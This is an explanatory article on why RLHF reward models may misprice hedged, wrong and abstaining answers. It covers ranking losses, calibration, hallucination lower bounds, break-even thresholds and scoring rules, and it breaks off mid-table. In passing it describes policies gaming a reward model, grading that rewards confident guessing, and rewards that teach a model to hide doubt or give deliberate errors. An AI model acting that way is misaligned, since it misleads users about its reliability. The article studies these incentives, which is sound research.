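# Why RLHF reward models misprice hedging, wrong answers and labelling errors

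## How chatbots are trained on human rankings, and the complaint about penalties

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next fragment of a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The resulting network may follow a question with an answer, or just as well with three more questions. RLHF is one of the steps that turn such a network into a chatbot. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. The developers then tune the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

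The reward model therefore sets the penalty for a mistake. A chatbot can give a false answer, add "I'm not sure" to a true one, or decline to answer, and no rulebook lists the penalty for each. The reward model scores each answer, and tuning makes low-scoring answers rarer.

RLHF became well known through ChatGPT, but it is now only one part of chatbot training. The RLHF Book, an online textbook with text from 2026, divides the work after pretraining into imitation of good answers, tuning on preferences (where RLHF dominates), and the newer reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that attach an uncertainty to their scores, still describes the standard RLHF process as fitting a reward model to pairwise comparisons and then tuning against it. Good preference data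 is expensive, and reward models trained on small, noisy datasets are imperfect.

### One question through the pipeline

Most later work follows the recipe used for InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" The correct answer is Canberra, and the tempting mistake is Sydney.

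Before any ranking starts, contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts and the developers train the model to imitate them, which teaches it to respond to questions with answers. Because a language model assigns probabilities to many continuations, the same question can produce different answers on different tries. Suppose two tries give "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest city." A labeller reads both and picks the first. The training record holds the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not how bad the rejected answer was. Ouyang and colleagues did collect quality ratings from 1 to 7 when they evaluated their finished models, but the formula that trains the reward model uses only the ranking.

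To save time, their labellers ranked between four and nine answers at once. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, and there were about 33,000 prompts. About 40 contractors did the labelling. Any two of them agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which the researchers considered high for so complex a task. Disagreement does not always mean that someone made an error, since two people can reasonably like different summaries of an article, but on a factual question at least one of them may have been wrong.

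The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it reads a question and an answer and puts out a single number. To connect these numbers with the labellers' picks, developers rely on an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is the exponential of a score r, this becomes

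P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, a two-point lead to 88%, and a three-point lead to 95%.

Training then minimises the ranking loss, which for a single pair is

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ).

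The lower the probability the reward model gave to the labeller's pick, the larger the loss. If the labeller picked the Canberra answer and it scores two points above the Sydney answer, the model gave that pick an 88% probability and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the Sydney answer leads by two points, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores strongly in the other direction. Repeating this over many thousands of pairs produces a network that also scores answers no labeller has seen.

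The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 5 and 3 fit the labeller's pick exactly as well as 105 and 103. The RLHF Book notes in its derivation that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no point that means "false". A penalty in this setting can only be how much lower one kind of answer scores than another kind of answer to the same question.

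In the last stage the developers tune the chatbot itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode is over. An algorithm called PPO adjusts the policy so that answers scoring better than expected for that prompt become more likely and answers scoring worse become less likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a charge at every token (word fragment) for drifting away from the model they had started from, the one trained on written demonstrations. The quantity that the tuning raises is roughly

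r(question, answer) − β × log( probability of the answer now / probability at the start ),

where β sets how tight the leash is.

The leash is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, called it "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). It gives high scores to responses that raters statistically seem to like, and if the tuning runs too long, the policy learns to game it. If labellers have mostly preferred answers without "I'm not sure", a reward model fitted to their picks can penalise that phrase even where the doubt is justified, and the policy will then use it less.

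### Five ways to answer

Much of the dispute concerns five outcomes that a ranking may not distinguish: a right answer stated plainly, a right answer with a hedge, a wrong answer stated plainly, a wrong answer with a hedge, and declining to answer.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Right, stated plainly | "Canberra." |
| Right, hedged | "I'm not sure, but I think it is Canberra." |
| Wrong, hedged | "I'm not sure, but I think it is Sydney." |
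| Wrong, stated plainly (a confident error) | "Sydney." |
| Abstention | "I don't know." |

Unlike an abstention, a hedged answer still names Canberra or Sydney, so it can be marked right or wrong. The appropriate penalty for each depends on how likely the model was to be correct. No model can be certain of everything, so some guessing is unavoidable.

A model's doubts are reliable if it is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers such a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

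Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It reports 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%, a gap of 15 points. It reports 50% confidence on the other 40 and gets 22 right, which is 55%, a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the questions, so it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. A model with a low ECE can still get many questions wrong, and its confidence may not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that reports 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right has an ECE of zero, but it reports the same confidence for its right and wrong answers.

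### Schulman's complaint

John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, co-authored the InstructGPT paper and, as Manke reported for the University of California, led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. In April 2023 he gave a talk on why systems like ChatGPT make things up, and The Decoder, an AI news site, reported on it.

His argument starts one stage before the reward model, with imitation. The facts a network absorbs in pretraining are like a graph stored inside it. If the demonstrations include a question about the genre of Star Wars, and the graph contains "sci-fi", training on the right answer teaches the model to say what it has stored. If they include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the graph does not contain it, training on the right answer teaches the model to produce a title whether or not it has one stored. The people who write the demonstrations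 cannot see the graph, so they cannot avoid the second case. Training can also teach a model to withhold facts it has stored.

Demonstrations can teach a model the wording of doubt, such as how to admit an error or challenge a false premise, but according to Schulman they cannot teach it when to use that wording. He thought this required reinforcement learning, because the model then produces its own answers and the reward depends on how they turn out. He was fairly optimistic about short factual questions, where language models seem able to estimate whether they have the answer.

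OpenAI was using a reward model trained on rankings. It predicted which of two answers was better but gave no effective signal of how much better, or how much more correct. Without that signal, Schulman argued, the policy cannot learn exactly when to answer and when to hold back. The labels also had faults, since labellers often lack the information they would need to check a claim. ChatGPT's answers are long, and few are entirely wrong. More often they mix true and false statements, in the extreme case with one mistake in 100 lines of code, and some statements are misleading without being strictly false. A single preference between two such answers gives little information about any one sentence in either. The process ends up rewarding, in Schulman's words, "what's convincing, what sounds right".

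The difference between two scores does reflect how lopsided the labellers' choices were, but whether it can serve as the size of a penalty is a separate problem. Schulman (2023) raises the worry more generally in the abstract of another talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which treats the method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what its designers want and what they get.

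The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg was persuaded by the argument and restated it within the month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). In his version, it applies to questions that a model must answer from its own stored knowledge, and much less to tasks such as summarising a text that the user supplies. Goldberg also sketched a reward that would help: very high for a correct answer, medium to low for abstaining, and strongly negative for a wrong answer. He added that this "is not easy to get right", because a model may never produce "I don't know", leaving nothing to reward, or may learn to produce it far too often.

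One reader objected under Goldberg's post that, in InstructGPT's own results, the models trained only by imitation made up facts less often than the models after RLHF, the reverse of what the argument would suggest. Another replied that this held only for the largest model, and by a small margin. The objection has some merit, but Ouyang and colleagues measured made-up facts on tasks that gave the model the source text, which Goldberg had excluded from the argument. On such tasks, InstructGPT invented information about half as often as the original GPT-3, 21% of the time against 41%. Neither result shows what RLHF does to a model that is asked for a fact it does not have.

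InstructGPT hedged too much, which does not fit the common picture of reward models that punish doubt. It sometimes replied to a simple question by saying there was no one answer and listing several, even when the context made one fairly clear. Ouyang and colleagues had instructed their labellers to reward epistemic humility. They suspected that the labellers had come to favour hedging and that the reward model had learned this preference, but they did not test this. If they are right, a learned penalty for doubt can be too small as well as too large, and a line in the labelling instructions can shift it.

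Diogo Almeida, a co-author of that paper, now describes the opposite fault. In AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a written version of a talk, he argues that a reward model can easily detect and penalise visible uncertainty, which gives the policy an incentive to sound confident. Almeida's company sells a rival training method, and the talk offers no measurements on this point.

People still make this complaint, but Schulman's version described OpenAI's practice in early 2023. According to The Decoder, he was reasoning from how the method works rather than reporting tests of a reward model. Researchers have since examined each part of the argument separately. The following sections cover their results on whether and in which direction the penalties that reward models learn are wrong, whether labelling errors make those penalties worse, and whether anyone can train better reward models.

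## When a model should guess, hedge or abstain

To call a penalty wrong, we need to know what the right one would be. The right penalty is hard to determine because training can't give a model every fact, so the model must sometimes guess or say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a well-calibrated pretrained model has to get some kinds of fact wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

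### Why some uncertainty remains

Their proof compares writing an answer with a task that sounds easier: looking at a finished answer and deciding whether it is valid. Half of the items in this judging test are valid texts from the same source as the training text. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can act as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every text. If |E| is the number of possible errors, the judge accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The theorem is

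error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid texts and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the cut-off is 1/364. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the cut-off, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the right date, but that date makes up half of the test, so its error rate is 50%. By the theorem, the error rate when writing is at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

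The factor of two has two sources. The first is errors that the judge wrongly accepts. Each has weight 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The second is valid texts that the judge wrongly rejects, which lie below the cut-off. A calibrated model has about the same share of its output below the cut-off as the training text has. Valid texts cannot make up all of that output, because there are few of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

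Calibration here is measured by δ, the gap between the share of the model's own output with probability above the cut-off and the share of the training text above it. Pretraining tends to close this gap. If a model gave its high-probability texts too much weight overall, scaling down all their probabilities would reduce the training loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss has a δ near zero. This is a weaker condition than a low ECE because it involves only one cut-off. It also concerns the probability of a text, not any confidence the model states.

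A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, which is consistent with the bound. If the training text answers 90% of the questions of some kind and the model answers none, δ is 0.9 and the bound falls below zero. A model can therefore avoid these errors by abstaining far more than its training text does, but next-word prediction alone doesn't train it to do that.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many errors to expect on arbitrary facts, their term for facts with no pattern to learn. Knowing a thousand birthdays, for example, doesn't help predict the next one. The estimate uses the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing's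 method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If 20 of the first 100 butterflies caught are the only ones of their species so far, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

The 20% figure leaves out three corrections. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts δ, a small term that depends on the number of wrong answers (2/364 for birthdays), and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero and the singleton rate is 20%, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with a million. With 10,000 examples, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is close to the best possible for large N, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate.

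The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask the same mix of questions that appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic, but they expect more errors where the assumptions fail. They cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between singletons and made-up facts.

The singleton rate doesn't help predict errors on facts that the training text repeats. Country capitals such as Canberra appear many times, so their singleton rate is zero and the lower bound it gives on errors is uninformative. Models rarely get capitals wrong, but they are known for inventing references to books and articles, which also tend to appear many times. These errors are consistent with a lower bound, but they must have another cause, perhaps that a neural network is a poor substitute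 for a database of titles.

For reward models, the more important limit is that the theorems apply only to pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, points out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never make anything up. So later training can remove the errors, but it cannot supply facts the model has never seen. Web search can supply many of them, though not an unlisted birthday. When the model lacks a fact, the reward determines whether it guesses.

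### The break-even probability

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the break-even probability. Below it, the model should abstain.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Average score for answering at 60% |
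|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

(The 2025 version prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. The correct figure is 3, as its own formula shows.)

A test can create the same incentive without any negative marks, by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. In general, if the rewards for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer are R, A and W, the break-even probability is

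(A − W) / (R − W).

This form is useful for reward models because their scores have no natural zero. Suppose a reward model scores the right answer to a question 4, "I don't know" 1 and the wrong answer −1. The break-even probability is 2/5, or 40%, and adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. The reward favours answering above 40% and abstaining below it, but a tuned policy won't switch at exactly that point, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model also affects its behaviour.

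Goldberg's suggested reward, which ranks abstaining between a right answer and a wrong one, fits this scheme. Under the break-even rule, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. With L = 0.1, the model should still guess whenever its chance of being right is above 9%.

Right-or-wrong grading, in which an abstention scores the same as an error, corresponds to L = 0. Kalai and colleagues' Observation 1 is that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Suppose a grader gives every response either 1 or 0, with 0 for all abstentions and 1 for at least one other response. The model can assign each response a probability of scoring 1. Because at least one response is certain to score 1, these probabilities add up to 1 or more. At least one response therefore has a positive expected score, which is better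 than the 0 for abstaining. For example, if all dates are equally likely, guessing any date for an unknown birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

Most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave none for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only a little. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has a higher accuracy score than its GPT-5-mini (20.6% against 16.0%), although o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by such scores.

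Observation 1 also covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, if the checking program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. It doesn't cover RLHF, because a reward model can score "I don't know" above a wrong answer, in which case its break-even probability is above zero. Researchers have to measure whether a reward model does this, and by how much.

### Adding the hedge

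Kalai and colleagues sort responses into right, wrong and abstaining, and they acknowledge that this leaves out answers such as "I would guess...". The same arithmetic extends to hedged answers. A hedge should cost something when the answer is right, because it makes a good answer less useful, and it should save something when the answer is wrong, because it warns the reader. Call the cost c and the saving s. Compared with hedging, a plain statement gains c with probability p and loses s with probability 1 − p, so the model should state the answer plainly when

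p > s / (c + s).

If a hedge costs 0.5 on a right answer and saves 2 on a wrong one, the threshold is 2/2.5, or 80%.

To see when abstaining is better still, suppose a plain wrong answer scores −3. A hedged right answer then scores 0.5 and a hedged wrong answer scores −1.

| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | Abstention | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −0.25 | 0 | Abstain |
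| 70% | −0.20 | +0.05 | 0 | Hedge |
| 90% | +0.60 | +0.35 | 0 | State plainly |

The model should abstain when its confidence is below 67%, hedge between 67% and 80%, and answer plainly above 80%. Without the option to hedge, it would abstain below 75%. Scoring hedges well therefore lets it give answers between 67% and 75% that it would otherwise withhold.

If a hedge saves nothing on a wrong answer, s is zero, the threshold falls to 0%, and the model should never hedge. The same is true if the reward takes 0.5 off every hedged answer, right or wrong. Then s is −0.5, and the plain answer scores half a point more at every level of confidence. Even this penalty, which many people would consider mild, removes any reason to hedge, because the model can always avoid it by leaving out "I'm not sure".

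Rewards can also favour hedging too much. If hedging doesn't reduce the reward for a right answer but does reduce the penalty for a wrong one, the model should hedge whenever it isn't certain. That would produce the kind of over-hedging that Ouyang and colleagues saw in InstructGPT. If hedging removes the whole penalty for a wrong answer and a hedged right answer still earns some reward, abstaining is never worthwhile, because a hedged guess can't lose reward.

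A right answer should score slightly lower when it is hedged, so a lower average score for hedged answers doesn't by itself show a fault in the reward model. Whether there is a fault depends on how much, if at all, hedging raises the score of a wrong answer, so researchers need to measure c and s separately.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence as a number, as in "Canberra, 70%". The reward should make 70% the best report when the true chance of being right is 70%. Researchers call a reward with this property a proper scoring rule, and they call it strictly proper if no other report does as well. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the field, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. He proposed penalising the squared error.

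Let c now be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is (c − y)². If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on what the model reports. The squared term is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report is optimal.

It may seem that the plain distance between confidence and outcome would work just as well. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, proposes such a reward in an appendix, as a way to keep RLHF from inflating confidence. It is −|c − y|, where c is the probability that the model gives to the option it selects. Sahoo points out that this reward is highest when the confidence exactly matches the outcome. That is true, but the outcome is always 0 or 1, and the model has to choose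 its confidence before it can know which. The average penalty is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c.

This is a straight line in c, so its lowest point is at one end. If p is above 50%, the line slopes down and the best report is 100%. If p is below 50%, the best report is 0%, or as close to it as the format allows. With four options, for example, the probability of the favourite cannot go below 25%. If p is exactly 50%, every report does equally well, including the honest one.

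Suppose the true chance of being right is 70%:

| Stated confidence | Average squared penalty | Average absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The absolute penalty rewards the overconfidence that Sahoo wanted to prevent. Sahoo suggested it for future work and did not train a model on it, so the paper's experiments don't depend on it. Statisticians have long known about the problem. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) uses absolute deviation as its example of an improper rule, and *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) shows that it fails because the expected score is linear. *Properization* (2018) describes a general method for repairing improper rules, and by its account the repaired version of this rule depends only on whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%.

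Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that another reward from 2026, which uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, is not proper either. Smoothing probably makes the problem less severe. If the measure were the success rate over a great many attempts at the same question, it would be close to p, and the absolute difference would be smallest near the honest report.

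A proper scoring rule can still reward deliberate errors, because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Under the squared penalty alone, a model that honestly reports a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 points on average, while one that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence loses nothing. Adding a point for a correct answer fixes this. The honest model's average reward becomes p², where p is its chance of being right, so a better chance always increases the reward. Tan and colleagues show that the calibration term must not outweigh this point. If it counts double, any model with less than a 50% chance of being right scores higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

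The squared penalty plus a point for being right turns out to be the break-even rule in another form. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model that states its confidence c without knowing the threshold t. If c is at least t, the answer goes out and earns 1 or 0. If c is below t, the system abstains and earns t. With every threshold from 0 to 1 equally likely, the average reward is

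c·y + (1 − c²)/2.

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2cy − c², which equals y − (c − y)², a point for being right minus a squared-error penalty. So this reward suits someone who has no idea how harmful a mistake will be and treats all thresholds as equally likely.

Other assumptions about the thresholds give other proper rules. If very low and very high thresholds are the most likely, the result resembles the logarithmic score, which penalises a wrong answer by −log(1 − c). The logarithmic score penalises a wrong answer twice as heavily at 99% confidence as at 90%, while the squared penalty is only about a fifth larger. Under both rules, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true confidence, so propriety alone cannot determine how large the penalty for a confident error should be.

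### Who sets the price

One objection to this approach is that L has no correct value. Kalai and colleagues (2026) agree that it depends on the context. Making up the meaning of an acronym does little harm, while making up the capacity of an elevator could be dangerous. In their 2025 version, they call it impractical to base penalties on real harms, since these vary with the problem, the application and the users. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, abstaining could be worth anything in between, so the break-even probability could be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

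The objection is correct, but some rewards are still better than others. A reward that gives a confident error the same score as "I don't know" suits only users who want a guess however unlikely it is to be right, as in an exam without negative marking. A flat penalty for hedging trains the model to hide its doubts, whether the user is asking about an acronym or about elevator safety.

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the prompt, for example that a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. Many exams for people do this or used to, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the rule removes the need to agree on a single value of L. A model that adjusts to the stated penalty can do best at every penalty, whereas if the penalty is hidden, one model may do best under lenient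 marking and another under strict marking.

Stating a penalty for wrong answers only works if models respond to it, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that frontier models almost never abstained on mathematics, medicine and science questions, despite explicit warnings of severe penalties. In a newer test by Kalai and colleagues, on obscure facts, four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still answered too often at the higher penalties. Training models with stated penalties doesn't guarantee that they will respond to them either. Wu and colleagues trained a small model by giving it a random threshold with each question and rewarding it accordingly, but its refusal rate barely depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even when there was no penalty for mistakes.

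They had more success when they trained the model to state its confidence under a proper scoring rule and used a separate step to compare that number with the user's threshold. The model then doesn't need to know L. This suits software that can act on a number, such as a system that sends doubtful answers to a person for checking. In conversation, a stated confidence can sound odd, and the 2025 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper gives the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." Some people would also ignore the number.

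Users rarely specify a penalty for wrong answers or a confidence threshold for answering, as Kalai and colleagues concede. A chatbot tuned with RLHF therefore learns the penalty from the reward model, which has to infer from the question alone that a mistake about an elevator deserves a larger penalty than a mistake about an acronym.

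## What a ranking can and cannot say about the size of a penalty

Rankings from many people give some signal of how much better one answer is than another, although Schulman complained that a ranking gives no effective one. When many people compare the same pairs of answers, they split 95 to 5 on some pairs and 60 to 40 on others, and training turns each split into a gap between the two answers' scores. But the split measures how reliably people prefer one answer, not how much harm the other does. These can differ greatly for wrong answers, because people can only mark down the errors they notice.

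### Score gaps are log-odds

Suppose many labellers compare answers A and B, and a fraction q of them pick A. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The average ranking loss over all these labels is

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d)).

The slope of this expression in d is σ(d) − q. The loss therefore falls as the gap widens until σ(d) equals q, and rises after that. The best gap is

d = ln( q / (1 − q) ),

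which is the log-odds of the labellers' choice. If 75% of them pick A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or 1.10. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), which proposes ways to compare preference datasets, writes the Bradley–Terry model in this log-odds form from the start.

*RewardUQ* notes that minimising the ranking loss is the same as minimising binary cross-entropy. Binary cross-entropy is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so a reward model minimises its expected loss by predicting the true probability that a labeller will pick one answer over another. It can therefore be perfectly calibrated about labellers' choices and still score Sydney above Canberra as the capital of Australia, if labellers tend to pick Sydney.

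Real datasets rarely show directly how labellers split between two answers. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, and you can't compute a frequency from one label. The reward model has to infer the split from similar pairs.

If every labeller picks A, the log-odds are infinite and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. The final gap therefore depends on when training stops and on whatever else limits the scores. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, which Kalai and colleagues call "only a vague ranking". If labellers followed this ranking perfectly, their choices would put the three outcomes in the right order but would not determine the gaps between them.

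### From labellers' choices to a break-even probability

Suppose labellers pick a right answer over an abstention 95% of the time, a gap of 2.94. Because they miss many errors, they pick an abstention over a wrong answer only 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41. The break-even probability is then 0.41/(2.94 + 0.41), or 12%.

| Labellers pick right answer over abstention | Labellers pick abstention over wrong answer | Score gaps | Break-even probability |
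|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 2.94 and 2.94 | 50% |
| 95% | 60% | 2.94 and 0.41 | 12% |
| 95% | 50% | 2.94 and 0 | 0% |
| 95% | 40% | 2.94 and −0.41 | None: always guess |

In the second row, a policy with a 15% chance of being right still gets more expected reward from guessing than from saying "I don't know". The low penalty for wrong answers comes entirely from disagreement among labellers, none of whom decided that wrong answers are nearly harmless. In the last row, labellers usually pick the wrong answer over "I don't know", so guessing earns more reward even when the guess is certain to be wrong.

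The table assumes that labellers compare only right answers with abstentions and abstentions with wrong answers. In the second row, the two gaps add up to 3.35, which implies that 97% of labellers would pick a right answer over a wrong one. Labellers who miss many errors would not be that reliable. Suppose the dataset also contains an equal number of right-against-wrong pairs, and labellers pick the right answer in 75% of them. No set of three scores fits all three percentages. The loss is lowest when the right answer scores 1.73 above the abstention and the abstention scores the same as the wrong answer. These scores miss each percentage by ten points, and they lower the break-even probability from 12% to zero. Pairs of attempted answers are probably the most common kind in practice, since chatbots attempt most questions.

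Even if labellers never missed an error, their rankings would not show how harmful each error is. Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of answers, one where the worse answer has an obvious spelling mistake and one where it gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same size. Likewise, if labellers catch the acronym and elevator mistakes 95% of the time, both get a penalty of 2.94. If they catch the elevator mistake less often because the capacity is harder to look up, the more dangerous mistake gets the smaller penalty.

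Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that no algorithm given only rankings can always select the model its developer would prefer, because rankings don't show which questions matter more. Training still has to trade questions off against one another. They tracked 100 held-out examples through one run of DPO, a method that tunes a policy directly on pairs of answers. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

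### When the reward model cannot recognise the error

So far we have assumed that the reward model can score right and wrong answers separately, but it may not be able to. A labeller can look up the capital of Australia, whereas the reward model must score new answers from what its network has stored. Where it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, it can only score them as the same type of response.

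Suppose 70% of the attempted answers in the data are right. The labellers in the second row of the table then pick the attempted answer over "I don't know" 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% = 78.5% of the time. The reward model scores every attempt, right or wrong, 1.30 above an abstention, so the policy gains by answering whatever its chance of being right. If only 10% of the attempts had been right, labellers would pick the attempt 45.5% of the time, every attempt would score 0.18 below an abstention, and the policy would gain by never answering. Because this reward model gives right and wrong attempts the same score, it can train a policy to abstain on a whole kind of question, such as unlisted birthdays, but not to abstain only when that policy is unsure.

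The problem is worse for hedges. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer the plain version of a right answer, and 80% prefer the hedged version of a wrong one. Both preferences are sensible. If the reward model can recognise errors, hedging lowers the reward by 0.85 on a right answer and raises it by 1.39 on a wrong one, so the policy maximises expected reward by answering plainly only when it is more than 62% sure. Now suppose the reward model can't recognise errors, and 80% of the answers in the data are right. Labellers then pick the plain version in 60% of all pairs. The reward model learns to subtract 0.41 from every hedged answer, so the policy maximises expected reward by never hedging.

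Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that some of this problem remains even with unlimited comparisons and no labelling mistakes. They treat tuning as an election in which the questions are the voters and the model's ways of answering are the candidates. The model can't tell similar questions apart perfectly, so it has to use one way of answering for a whole group. Earlier research they cite found that standard RLHF then chooses by the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns one point from each voter for every candidate it beats.

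Their argument applies to hedging. If the model's answer would be right, the ranking from best to worst is plain answer, hedged answer, abstention. If it would be wrong, the order is reversed. Suppose first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. With a chance p of being right, a plain answer averages 2p points, an abstention averages 2(1 − p), and a hedged answer always gets 1. The plain answer wins when p is above 50% and abstention wins when it is below. All three tie at 50%, so the hedge never wins outright. Yet hedging was the best choice between 67% and 80% in the previous section's scoring example, which has the same rankings. Zhao and colleagues use the term "compromise candidate" for an option like this, which never comes first on any one question but may do best overall.

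The paper's main theorem says that for any training algorithm and any pretrained model, there is some objective on which the tuned model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of ways of answering. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how large the loss usually is. The paper also reports a test on 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro standing in for a labeller. In a substantial majority of cases, Gemini preferred a direct correct solution to a correct one that reconsidered a step. This suggests that visible doubt makes a correct answer less likely to be chosen. The test included no wrong answers, where doubt would have been useful.

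### Random mistakes put a ceiling on the gap

Suppose each label flips at random with probability e. A pair that labellers would have decided for A a fraction q of the time now shows A as the winner a fraction

q′ = (1 − e)q + e(1 − q)

of the time. Even a unanimous preference appears as 1 − e, so no gap can exceed ln((1 − e)/e). The ceiling is 2.20 at 10% noise and 1.10 at 25%. Large gaps lose the most, as these cases at 10% noise show:

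| Gaps without noise (right over abstention, abstention over wrong) | Break-even probability | Gaps with 10% flips | Break-even probability with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 75% | 1.42 and 2.18 | 61% |
| 2.94 and 2.94 | 50% | 1.82 and 1.82 | 50% |
| 2.94 and 0.41 | 12% | 1.82 and 0.32 | 15% |

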